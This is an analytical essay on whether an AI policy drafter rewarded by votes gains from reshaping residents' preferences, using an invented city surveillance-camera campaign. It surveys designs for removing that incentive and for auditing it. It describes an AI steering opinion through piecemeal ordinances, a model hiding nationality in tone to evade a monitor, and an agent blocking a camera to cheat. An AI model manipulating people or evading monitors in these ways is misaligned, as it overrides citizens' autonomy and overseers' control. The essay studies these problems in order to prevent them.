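| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 1.12 |

If the effect fades at the slower rate, the drafter recovers its loss from the campaign by the fourth vote. If distrust made the gain 28 per cent smaller throughout, the drafter would still recover its loss within a year. But if the city votes only once a year, about an eighth of the effect is left by the second vote after the campaign, and the drafter never recovers its loss.

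The campaign must also raise support enough to be worthwhile. If the drafter's vote forecasts are typically off by six points, it needs about five more points of support to raise an ordinance's chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.8. A written message moved opinion by about 7 points among people whom researchers paid to read it. If we crudely treat those points as votes and half the voters read the drafter's explanations, support rises by 3.5 points and the chance of passing reaches 0.72, so the campaign is still worthwhile. If only a quarter read them, the chance is 0.61 and the campaign is not quite worthwhile, however many votes follow.

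These calculations may overstate the drafter's influence in one respect, because the experiments measured opinions only on the question the AI had argued about. A resident whom the drafter persuades to accept a parking charge may be no more willing to accept a new bus lane, let alone a housing plan.

The drafter would do better to keep to one subject, where it could influence later votes without giving up support now. For example, the best argument for charging a dollar an hour for parking in the city centre is also a good argument for extending the charge to the next street. Such an argument wins votes now, and it helps the drafter again if any of its effect lasts until another vote on the subject. Of the kinds of influence researchers have measured, this is the one a drafter could most plausibly benefit from.

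The drafter could gain even more from an enacted policy. If residents come to like a charge, as Stockholm's residents did, their support need not fade while the charge stays in force, and the drafter has already earned its reward for passing it. But Stubager's results suggest that the drafter can't count on this. Trust in the drafter might work like party loyalty and have a large effect on support for unpopular ordinances, but no one has measured how long such an effect lasts or whether an AI can earn that trust. Changing what residents see every day seems less promising, because even six months of altered feeds did little and a drafter doesn't usually control a feed.

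How far a drafter could move preferences depends largely on whether the effects of repeated explanations add up. Suppose each month's explanation moves support by 3.5 points, fades in the way described above, and adds fully to the ones before it. After a year, the drafter would start each vote with about 10 points of support left over from earlier explanations. It would have far less if residents had heard all the arguments within the first few months and later explanations added little. Most of the experiments tested one or two conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) had 770 Italians discuss the same topic with a language model in each of four weeks, which is closer to what a drafter would do, but four weeks covers only one round in a city that votes monthly.

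## Whose judgement counts when preferences change

If the effects of repeated explanations accumulate, a city could come to approve a policy it once rejected. It is unclear whether that approval would justify the policy. *Constructive Alignment* describes this problem for AI systems in general. A system that only has to satisfy the preferences people express can do so by respecting their choices or by shaping what they want, and the paper argues that satisfaction alone doesn't show which it did.

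Suppose a city has no street cameras, and its drafter gets a higher reward if the city adopts a surveillance network. The network would put a camera on every corner, recognize faces and store a year of footage. Before the first round, 40 per cent of residents support it and 60 per cent would rather have no cameras.

The drafter then proposes the network in five parts: cameras in car parks, cameras on main streets, cameras everywhere, face recognition, and the year of storage. The first four ordinances pass with 55 per cent of the vote and the fifth with 70 per cent. By then, 70 per cent of residents support the whole network. The same people vote every time, so the rise in support comes entirely from residents changing their minds.

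Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide whose preferences an AI should serve when those preferences change. The table applies six of them to the city, treating the majority at each moment as a single person. Its figures are invented.

| Whose view decides | Support for the network | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Residents before the first round | 40% | No |
| Residents at each vote | 55% for each of the first four parts, 70% for the fifth | Yes |
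| Residents after the fifth round | 70% | Yes |
| Residents as they would have become without the drafter | 46% | No |
| A privileged "correct" view | Depends on who defines it | Unclear |
| Every version of the public | 40% at the lowest | No |

### The public before, during and after

The drafter had not yet influenced the original residents, which is a good reason to listen to them. People also sometimes want their earlier preferences to bind them later. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her get healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. A city's residents might similarly want to be held to a camera ban they adopted before a frightening crime.

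But a drafter that served only residents' original preferences would have to disregard anything they learned later. Suppose a neighbouring city already has the network, and 70 per cent of its residents support it when their drafter starts work. If they later began to care more about privacy, the drafter's best strategy could be to talk them out of it. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking residents again every year might not solve the problem, because people whose views the drafter has preserved will repeat them.

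Serving people's original preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Residents could likewise vote for cameras and come to hate living with them, while the drafter kept defending the cameras because residents had originally wanted them.

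Elections normally go by the views people hold when they vote. The network does well by that standard, since every part won a majority. But the original residents never voted on the whole network, and those who completed it had already been through four rounds of explanations.

If we add up satisfaction over time, whether the campaign raises the total depends on how many rounds we count. Suppose each round's score is the percentage of residents who are content with the rules in force. Without the campaign, the score is 60 every round if nobody's opinion changes. With it, the score is 55 in each of the first four rounds and 70 from then on.

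| Rounds counted | No cameras | Five-part campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 290 |
| 6 | 360 | 360 |
| 7 | 420 | 430 |
| 12 | 720 | 780 |

The campaign is ahead from the seventh round on. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, people whose preferences have changed supply most of the ratings.

The case for asking residents only at the end is that people often judge a policy better once they know what it is like. But this standard restrains the drafter even less, because residents' original objections no longer count. It would justify converting Bob even if the AI had only one step. Carroll and colleagues see a similar standard in the usual way of training chatbots, where people compare answers after reading them, which can reward flattery.

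Whether hindsight deserves more weight depends on why people changed their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on AI systems that learn from people's moral judgements, separates legitimate changes, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. If residents changed their view of cameras after considering all the evidence, the later view is probably the better guide. If their answers vary from week to week for no particular reason, the latest one deserves no extra weight.

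### A correct view, or everyone's agreement

A city could try to avoid choosing between earlier and later residents by asking what they would want under ideal conditions. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for AI, based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals. The philosopher Roderick Firth had earlier imagined an ideal observer who knows everything.

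Nobody can poll such residents, so someone has to decide what they would say, and a drafter that claimed to know the correct view could override every vote. Supporters of the network will claim that fully informed residents would see how many crimes it solves, while opponents will claim they would see how often officials misuse the footage. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that an AI could work out people's "true" preferences from what they say and do. The AI would need an accurate account of their biases, which earlier research has shown is impossible to learn in general.

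Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which lets an AI influence people only if every version of them would be at least as satisfied with the result as with inaction. In their notation, a strategy π must meet the condition

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

where EU_θ(π) is the total rating that people in state of mind θ would be expected to give to π, and π₀ is doing nothing, as before. If several strategies pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another.

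The surveillance network fails because the original residents prefer no cameras, but a smaller scheme might pass. Suppose 55 per cent of the original residents and 65 per cent of the later ones would accept cameras in car parks if the city deleted the footage after a day. The drafter could propose that scheme as long as no other version of the public objected.

But the rule covers every state of mind that the AI could bring about, including ones that never occur. The drafter could presumably frighten residents until they thought any money not spent on cameras was wasted. That version of the public would object to new street lamps, so the drafter couldn't propose them. If the versions disagree enough, the AI may do nothing, as happens with Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers should ask in such cases whether to build the system.

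The rule is even harder to apply to a whole public. If "every version" means every resident at every moment, one person can block a bus lane. If it means the majority at each moment, the drafter can ignore the same minority in every round. The rule also favours whatever is already in place, so it would keep the cameras out of one city but protect them in the neighbouring city, which already has them.

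Each of the eight answers either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences change. They hope AI systems can make similarly acceptable trade-offs even if no answer is clearly best.

### What would have happened without the drafter

The table gives a figure of 46 per cent for a city without the drafter, but it is difficult to determine what would have happened in such a city. For a recommender, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used a random feed as a stand-in for no influence. The equivalent for a city would be random ordinances, which no council would enact. The city would need another baseline, and several are plausible.

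| What happens without the drafter | Support after five rounds | Verdict on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody proposes cameras, and opinion follows the national news | 46% | No |
| The council proposes the network once, and a civil-liberties group campaigns against it | 34% | No |
| The council proposes the network after a series of burglaries | 54% | Yes |

Someone who wants the network could choose the forecast in which the public would have come to support it anyway. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which studies whole populations rather than single users, notes that values change through cultural drift, new generations and sudden changes in circumstances. Forecasting what the public would want without the AI drafter requires predicting all of these changes.

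Rival campaigns add another complication because some of them exist only in response to the drafter. Suppose the drafter's explanations raised support from 46 to 80 per cent, and an opposition group that formed to fight them brought it back down to 70. The 24-point rise from the baseline understates the drafter's own effect by ten points, because it also includes the effect of a group that would not have existed without the drafter.

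The policy may also change who lives in the city. People who hate being watched may leave, and others may move in because they feel safer there. The public that would have existed without the drafter then includes people who now live somewhere else, and it isn't obvious whether their judgement should count.

A city could compare itself with similar places that have no drafter. But news about the cameras would reach those places too, and if most cities bought the same drafter, few places would be left for comparison. Carroll and colleagues assume that a do-nothing baseline exists, but acknowledge that it is hard to define in practice. They recommend more caution about influence where defining it is especially hard, which for a policy drafter would be nearly always.

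Even a perfect forecast would describe a public shaped by other influences. Residents of a city that has never had cameras judge them partly by what they are used to. If local newspapers had spent years exaggerating crime, the baseline would reflect that too.

### Asking people how they want to change

Another approach is to ask people which changes they would welcome. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to penalizing a recommender for every departure from a "natural" course, because users like some of the changes it causes. They want systems to learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't.

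People may also have preferences about what they will like in the future. One of the two writers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. People may also care about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin distinguish self-development from manipulation partly because the person permits it, and they don't think manipulation has to be covert.

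Before the first round, the city could ask residents what should be allowed to change their minds about cameras. Perhaps 80 per cent would welcome results from a trial, but only 15 per cent a series of ballots that each made the next step seem small. The drafter's five-part campaign would then have shaped opinion in a way most residents had rejected in advance, whatever they thought of the cameras afterwards.

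Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a system might change them too. For example, a drafter could use its first explanation to praise people who get used to new things, and its later campaign would then have residents' permission. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily a system could change meta-preferences.

The question of whose judgement counts also arises for meta-preferences. If the city uses the meta-preferences residents had before the first round, it can lock those in. If it asks again after the fifth round, the drafter may have shaped the answers. Asking residents what meta-preferences they would like to have doesn't help, since there could always be another level of preferences above those.

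Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before each change, and compare this to the ratings that warn people about a film's content. But a rating only describes the film, whereas meaningful consent would require the drafter to predict how an explanation would change residents, and the same predictions would help it to manipulate them. Residents who refuse consent also can't opt out the way viewers can skip a film, because they still have to live under whatever their neighbours approve.

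### Preferences that adapt to what seems possible

Residents may also have come to support the cameras because they stopped believing they could avoid them. In *The Market and the Forum*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1986) discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If we go only by the fox's preferences, he loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour *because* he can't have them, so his preference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

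The foreword to Elster's *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt completely to whatever happens to them. Every policy would then satisfy them, so their satisfaction would give us no reason to choose one policy over another. Likewise, if an AI drafter could get residents to like any policy, their approval would no longer help us choose between policies.

Elster wants preferences to be autonomous, which depends on how people came to have them, not on what they are. He admits he can't define autonomy directly, so he lists processes that undermine it, including adapting to what is possible, wanting something because it is forbidden, copying other people, and resisting or chasing novelty for its own sake.

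The city can then ask how much of the 30-point rise in support came from learning. Suppose 12 points came from residents who saw the cameras solve crimes, 11 from residents who decided the network was inevitable and stopped minding it, and 7 from residents who followed their neighbours. If we count only the original supporters and those who learned something, support is 52 per cent, still a majority. If only 8 points had come from learning, it would be 48 per cent.

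No survey could divide people up so neatly, but the city could test for adaptation by asking residents how they would vote if a "no" were certain to remove every camera and end the matter for ten years. Those who had accepted the cameras only because they seemed inevitable might go back to opposing them.

Some of the original residents may have opposed cameras only out of habit, so Elster's standard doesn't automatically favour them. A preference can also be autonomous and still be unacceptable. Residents might freely and thoughtfully support cameras because they expect the police to use them against a group they dislike. Elster argues that we can leave consumers to their own tastes when their choices affect only themselves, but that political choices affect other people, who may object to the preferences behind those choices.

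Elster is sympathetic to the idea that public discussion improves preferences. In a debate, people have to argue for the common good, and over time they may come to care about it. But they may also just bring their opinions into line with what they have been saying in public, which he doesn't count as autonomous. He also worries that groups reinforce their members' mistakes, whereas the errors of people who decide separately may partly cancel out. He would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it, because unanimity may come from conformity. By that standard, it is slightly reassuring that 30 per cent still oppose the network.

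### Independent approval or the power to object

Elster looks at what happened in residents' minds, but political theorists also disagree about whether it matters who caused the change. On one view, approval justifies power only if people form it independently of those seeking power. The philosopher Bernard Williams held a version of this view, the Critical Theory Principle, which Aytac (2021) examines in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. If people accept a justification for power only because that power produced their acceptance, their acceptance doesn't count. Under this principle, a state that indoctrinates children in compulsory schools can't cite their later loyalty as proof that it deserves to rule, because the justification would be circular.

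Williams was writing about states, but his principle extends easily to the surveillance network. If residents support the network only because of the drafter's explanations and the earlier ordinances, their 70 per cent support does nothing to justify it. In an essay reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, Williams also argued that a state owes a justification to each person it claims the right to coerce, not just to a majority. The drafter would therefore have to justify the network even to a resident whom the cameras repeatedly misidentify as a thief.

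Aytac objects that the principle rules out too much. Some people accept a state's power because its treatment of *others* has become part of their identity. The state's use of power has produced their acceptance without coercing or dominating them. For example, residents may support the cameras because they are proud that their city is tough on vandals. Aytac would revise the principle to exclude only acceptance that comes from domination, including subtle coercion. A strict version would also be hard to satisfy anywhere, since schools, laws and political campaigns influence almost everyone's opinions.

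The political theorist Lisa Disch starts from that fact. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011), she observes that scholars expect representatives to respond to what citizens want, but research finds that what citizens want depends on context. She faults the scholars' expectation rather than the citizens. It rests on what she calls the "bedrock norm", the assumption that people settle their preferences before they deal with political institutions. In her view, representation always helps to form those preferences. According to Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022), Disch thinks leaders mobilize people by building constituencies, and that this helps citizens take part in politics.

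If every public is subject to influence, the drafter's role in changing minds isn't enough to discredit the result. Disch measures legitimacy by the "reflexivity" of the whole political system, which in practice means whether citizens can contest what others claim and do on their behalf.

The two views can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the drafter caused all of the new support, but residents could publish replies alongside its explanations, get the police data and put a repeal on the ballot. Their approval would still be discounted under Williams's principle, but it could pass Disch's test. Now suppose residents came to like cameras because of a television series that the drafter had nothing to do with. Their approval would be independent, but if only the drafter could propose a repeal, they could not act on second thoughts. The city in the running example does badly on both tests because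 the drafter shaped opinion and controls the ballot.

Contestation is much easier to check than what residents would have thought without the drafter, which nobody can observe. Anyone can find out whether opponents can force a vote. But Disch was writing about human representatives, who usually have rivals, and a right to object does little if people no longer want to use it. Pettit's idea of citizens as editors has the same weakness.

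*Constituency Deliberation* objects more broadly that representatives are supposed to respond to interests they help create, and that no empirical test can separate educating constituents from manipulating them. It also argues that elite competition and public contestation do not make representation legitimate. That claim may be too strong for a city deciding whether to trust a drafter, since an opposition that can win a repeal at least gives residents a way to undo its policies.

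Surveillance could weaken that opposition. A parking charge leaves its opponents as free to organize as before, but a facial recognition network can record who goes to a meeting against it. Fewer residents might then dare to object, even if they kept every formal right to do so.

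## Ways to remove the incentive and what they cost

Once a drafter has persuaded a city to accept a surveillance network, few residents may still dare to object, so it would be better to build a drafter that gains nothing by reshaping residents' preferences. The argument that it does gain had four premises: the reward counts later votes, what the drafter does now changes those votes, some states of opinion yield more approval than others, and the extra approval is worth more than what the drafter gives up for it. Designers can remove the incentive by making any one of these false. Most methods for doing this come from research on recommenders, language models and toy environments, and none of that research tested a policy drafter.

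### Counting only this month's vote

The simplest method is to reward the drafter only for the current vote, which makes the first premise false. In the example with three rounds of explanations about traffic, the drafter would lose 0.2 in each of those rounds and get no credit for the easier votes afterwards, so it would never gain from the campaign.

The drafter would also have no reason to propose anything whose benefits arrive late. If a six-month parking trial wins 55 per cent of the vote and repainting the benches wins 90, it will repaint the benches. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, suggest a way to keep some foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the reward has two parts:

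r = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward, such as the share of the vote, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training optimizes only one step ahead, so all the planning has to come from the overseer. Suppose officials add 0.50 for the trial, because it would show whether charging reduces traffic, and 0.05 for the benches. The trial then scores 1.05 and the benches 0.95.

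Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a language model that reviewed made-up loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. But the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

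Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the rewriting step credit for the later decision, and the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text, where the monitor missed it. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. MONA gave the rewriting step no such credit, and changing the nationality on an application no longer affected the decision. A drafter could use the tone of its explanations in much the same way, and each explanation would pass inspection while the effect appeared only in later votes.

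For this to work, overseers have to judge an action by the results they predict, without looking at the actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead scored each rewritten application by the decision a frozen model made from it, the hidden signals came back. A city would make the same mistake if it graded the March explanation by how residents voted in April.

Automating the overseer is also hard. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses another of the original tests, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original data, an ordinary learner cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, and a MONA learner with a perfect overseer never did. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best run with this model had no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per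 cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with the perfect overseer. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat.

A drafter trained this way can still shape residents' preferences, for example by winning a single round with a false explanation that residents go on believing. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattery, and advise making each step small enough for overseers to evaluate. An ordinance that has the council sell its car parks may be too big a step, because residents will rearrange their lives around the sale for years.

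An AI drafter can also change the public's preferences by accident. If two explanations would win the same number of votes today, the drafter has no reason to avoid the one that leaves people afraid of crime for a decade.

The overseers may also want residents to change. Officials who think the public is wrong about traffic could rate highly an explanation that prepares it for a congestion charge. The drafter would then reshape the public because the overseers had asked it to, though they would at least understand the plan. Farquhar and colleagues consider the restriction to plans that overseers understand both the method's purpose and its main drawback, because overseers won't approve a brilliant plan they can't follow.

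### Moving drafters between cities

A city could let the drafter plan ahead but rotate drafters so that a different one receives the reward. This method, called context swapping, worked in Krueger and colleagues' simple tests but failed in their news simulation.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) points out that rotation weakens the incentive without removing it, because each learner eventually returns to where it started. For persuasion, weakening the incentive may be enough. With 20 cities and monthly moves, a drafter would return after 20 months. By the fading figures used earlier, about 5 per cent of the effect of its explanations would remain, and at a monthly discount factor of 0.9 the drafter would give votes at that point about 12 per cent of the weight of today's. The persuasion would therefore be worth less than 1 per cent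 of what it would be worth in an immediate vote. Rotation may work less well for enacted policies, because residents who have come to like a parking charge may still like it 20 months later.

When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the news simulation, rotation slowed the recommenders' learning, and users' interests changed less at first. But the rotated recommenders later became more accurate, and users' interests ended up changing more. In that simulation, a recommender that guesses people's interests well also strengthens those interests, even without an incentive to do so.

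Rotation also doesn't reduce the incentive if the 20 drafters are copies of one model and the vendor trains that model on all the results together. Each copy loses votes by preparing its city for the next copy, but the total across all copies goes up. To prevent this, the vendor would have to keep the drafters' rewards and training separate and give up pooling what they learn. The cities would lose local knowledge, because every drafter would arrive knowing little about the place and leave a month later. Longer terms would reduce that loss, but they would give each drafter more time to gain votes from its own campaigns and a final month to oversell.

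### Scoring drafts by what residents used to want

The city could also base each draft's reward on a model's prediction of how residents would vote if they still had their earlier preferences, as in the two-step method for using old ballots. The real vote still decides what becomes law, but it doesn't affect the reward, so the third premise fails.

If the city rewards the drafter only for ordinances that pass *and* that the old model scores highly, the drafter again needs real residents' votes and has an incentive to keep residents from changing their old opinions. Scoring drafts whether or not they pass avoids this version of the lock-in problem.

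A model of old preferences also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to their feed. A recommender that relies on the old model will keep showing them very little politics. Similarly, a drafter could keep writing ordinances that fit what residents used to want, and it would lose no reward even if residents voted them down every month.

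Updating the model regularly, say once a year, is the obvious solution, but it can strengthen the incentive. In the earlier example, a campaign raised the chance of passing by 0.3, and as its effect faded it added about 1.1 passes over the next twelve votes. If the city takes its annual survey just after the campaign, the new model preserves the effect at full strength. The drafter then gets 0.3 in each of the next twelve rounds, or 3.6 in all. The city could avoid this by surveying only people who had not read the explanations, if it could find enough of them.

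### Giving no credit for changed minds

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest a more flexible approach. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, and they give political beliefs as a possible example. Under a *path-specific objective*, a system gets credit for the effects of an action except for those that run through something delicate. An ordinary system picks the action a with the highest value of

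U(a, Z(a))

where U is the total reward and Z(a) stands for the preferences people will have after that action. The path-specific version replaces this with

U(a, Z(ā))

where ā is a default action, such as a plain notice of the ordinance. The drafter's actions still change residents, so the second premise remains true in the city, but training calculates the reward as if it were false.

The very first example in which the drafter gained from shaping shows the difference. The figures are percentages of yes votes, without discounting.

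| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit current opinion | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Change opinion first, ordinary reward | 54 | 64 | 64 | 182 |
| Change opinion first, path-specific reward | 54 | 60 | 60 | 174 |

The drafter would still win 64 per cent in the later votes, but it would get credit for only the 60 per cent it would have won anyway.

The approach still lets the drafter respond when the public's preferences change. In a small test by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because it plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. If the person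 falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short way. A drafter could likewise respond to a change of opinion caused by petrol prices without being rewarded for changing opinion itself.

They also tried this in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, since it seems fair to win loyalty by giving good service. They tried three stand-ins for undisturbed interests: users' initial interests, the interests users would have had with a random recommender, and a simple rule for how interests develop. All three reduced the change in interests by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

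But interests still changed. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless, a property that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call *stability*. They say proving it is an open problem. For example, if the content someone finds most interesting today would also radicalize them, a recommender that optimizes only for today's interest will still radicalize them.

The calculation is also difficult. Nobody can observe how residents would have voted on the same ordinance with different preferences, so beyond a single step the designers have to simulate this or make further assumptions. They also have to choose a default action, which raises the baseline problem again, and decide which parts of residents' minds are delicate. If they treat an explanation's effect on the vote it accompanies as delicate, the drafter gets no reward for explaining its ordinances well, but if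 they leave that effect out, as in the table, the drafter still has a reason to mislead people about the ordinance in front of them.

The city would also lose some of the benefit of honest persuasion. A drafter that tells residents how much traffic comes from drivers looking for parking gets no credit when that knowledge improves their later decisions. Ashton and Franklin object to path-specific objectives, as they do to penalties, because causal analysis can't show which changes people would welcome.

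### Making influence expensive

The fourth premise fails if the drafter loses more than it gains by shaping preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a penalty for ignoring users' initial and "natural" preferences worked, with some loss of engagement.

How a city charges the penalty matters as much as its size. Suppose the gain doesn't fade in the campaign that loses the drafter 0.6 passes and then gains it 0.3 in every later round. Over 12 rounds the drafter comes out 2.1 ahead, so a single fine of more than 2.1 removes the incentive. Over 24 rounds it comes out 5.7 ahead, and a fine just above 2.1 is too small. Over enough rounds, the gains will exceed any fixed fine. If the city instead takes away 0.3 in every round in which opinion differs from the baseline by that much, the drafter ends up 0.6 behind however many rounds there are.

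The city would then have to measure the difference every month. Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model trained only on users' choices could do this for a recommender. They scored each system by adding its engagement to its two ratings by undisturbed preferences. For a penalized system trained in simulation, the model estimated a score of 15.15, close to the true 15.52. For an unpenalized system it estimated 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. The model still ranked the two systems correctly, but it greatly overestimated the score of the one that changed people more. A city that used such a model to set penalties could therefore set them too low for the drafter that changes residents' preferences most.

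A stricter rule would forbid any departure from the baseline. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven other objectives in their work on changing preferences, and in most of their examples it allows the AI only to do nothing. Even a mild penalty for departures gives the drafter some reason to withhold useful facts.

### Rewarding results instead of votes

If rewarding approval is the problem, a city might instead reward the drafter for less traffic or cleaner air. The drafter would then no longer gain from harmless ordinances about benches, or from promising benefits that never arrive.

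However, this gives the drafter a policy goal, and a drafter with a policy goal has the most to gain from changing people's minds. Suppose a one-dollar parking charge cuts traffic by 10 per cent and a two-dollar charge cuts it by 18 per cent, but residents will accept only the first. A drafter rewarded for reducing traffic gains another 8 percentage points every month if it can get residents to accept the two-dollar charge.

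Language model researchers disagree somewhat about whether feedback should wait until outcomes are known. Liang and colleagues found that rating a shopping assistant after customers knew the outcome made it more honest. Farquhar and colleagues reply, in the MONA paper, that such feedback helps with flattery but also rewards multi-step plans. They think it would be safer for feedback to very capable future systems to rely on overseers' predictions, with flattery handled another way. For a drafter, the choice depends on whether the city is more worried about exaggerated claims this month or a campaign that lasts all year.

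The city could instead reward the drafter for accurately predicting what each ordinance will do. The drafter would then gain little by getting a more ambitious charge passed. But it could score well by proposing trivial ordinances with predictable effects, such as repainting a bench, so the city would have to assign the topics. Someone would also have to choose which results to measure, a choice that citizens currently make for themselves when they vote.

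### Rivals and citizens' proposals

All the methods so far change the drafter's reward. A city could also change the voting rules so that someone other than the drafter can put proposals on the ballot.

Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model shows how much the outcome depends on who can make proposals. Suppose the status quo is −3, the median voter's ideal is 0, and the drafter wants the highest policy it can get. If anyone can propose, somebody will offer the median voter's ideal, which will beat every alternative.

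| | Only the drafter can propose | Anyone can propose |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter's ideal is 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The drafter persuades the median voter to move to 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Gain from persuasion | 2 | 1 |

Opening the ballot takes away most of the drafter's power and gives citizens a policy they like much better. The drafter still gains half as much as before from persuading them, and persuasion is now the only way it can get anything beyond what the median voter wants.

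A rival drafter can also collect some of the benefit. Suppose two drafters take turns, and each gets credit only for its own ordinances. One gives up 0.6 passes to run a campaign that makes residents more willing to approve traffic measures. The rival has the next turn, when the effect is strongest. If the effect fades at the rate given earlier, the first drafter gets back only about 0.45 passes on its six turns over the following year, so the campaign leaves it worse off. If it had every turn, it would get back about 1.1.

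This works only if the two drafters are really separate. Two from one vendor, trained on their combined results, would have the same incentive as one. It also assumes that the campaign helps both of them. If they want opposite things, each may try to move opinion out of the other's reach, as Kunievsky's rival elites do. Competition can also make explanations worse. When El and Zou trained language models to beat each other's campaign statements, disinformation went up every time.

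These calculations apply a 1978 political science model to software, and nobody seems to have tested them experimentally. In practice, residents would have longer ballots to read, and groups with money or time would find it easiest to use the power to propose. Still, this is the only method here that doesn't depend on knowing how the drafter was trained.

### Measuring what the drafter has changed

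Since every method can fail, someone should check whether the drafter is changing residents' preferences. The city could ask an auditor to choose 2,000 residents at random. Half would receive the drafter's explanations as usual, and the other half would agree not to read them and get a plain notice from the city clerk instead. Every few months, the auditor would ask both groups identically worded questions, including some about subjects that have never been on the ballot.

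Suppose one question is whether the city should charge for parking in the centre. After a year, support has risen from 40 to 52 per cent among residents who read the explanations and from 40 to 45 per cent in the unexposed panel. The estimated effect of exposure is

(52 − 40) − (45 − 40) = 7 points

With 1,000 people in a group, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 7-point estimate has a larger margin because it combines several percentages. How much larger depends on how the auditor does the survey.

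| Method, with 1,000 people per group | Margin of error (95%) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the groups only at the end | ±4.4 | 2.6 to 11.4 |
| Draw new people for each survey | ±6.1 | 0.9 to 13.1 |
| Ask the same people both times | ±3.6 | 3.4 to 10.6 |

The first row relies on random selection to make the groups alike at the start. The last row assumes that 20 per cent of the exposed group and 15 per cent of the panel changed their answers in either direction. It gives the smallest margin because most people's answers stay the same and cancel out.

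In all three cases, the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 7 points. A single month's explanation might move support by 3.5 points, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. The auditor would need about 13,000 people in each group, more people than some cities have, to reduce the margin of error to 1 point.

The panel comparison also misses any influence that reaches both groups. Panel members live under the same laws, so they pay the parking charge, sell their cars and get used to the result. They also talk to neighbours who have read the explanations. If 3 of the panel's 5 points came from living under the drafter's earlier ordinances, the drafter has moved the exposed group by 10 points, but the comparison shows only 7. The city could estimate some of this influence by starting the charge in one district six months before the next and comparing panel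 members in the two. It would also need to look at who votes, since a drafter that discourages its opponents from voting may change the result without changing anyone's answer.

The other check is Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison between the drafter and a second version trained in a setting where its actions couldn't change voters. The city can run it before the first ballot. The panel estimates how far residents' preferences have shifted, while the comparison suggests whether the drafter learned to shift them. If the panel shows a 7-point shift and the two drafters behave alike, the shift is probably a side effect, and removing the incentive won't stop it. The city would have to restrict what the drafter writes or how often.

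Putting the panel's results into the reward, so that the drafter loses points when answers to the auditor's questions change, may teach it to change opinions the auditor never asks about. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because whatever the monitor can't detect survives. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) does recommend something like this reward for AI systems in general. It argues that current training considers only people's immediate preferences and should use long-term measures of how users change as constraints or feedback.

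The auditor could keep the questions secret and report only to the council. But if the council has the drafter retrained each time the panel finds something, and stops when the panel finds nothing, the council is still selecting for the same kind of drafter, only more slowly.
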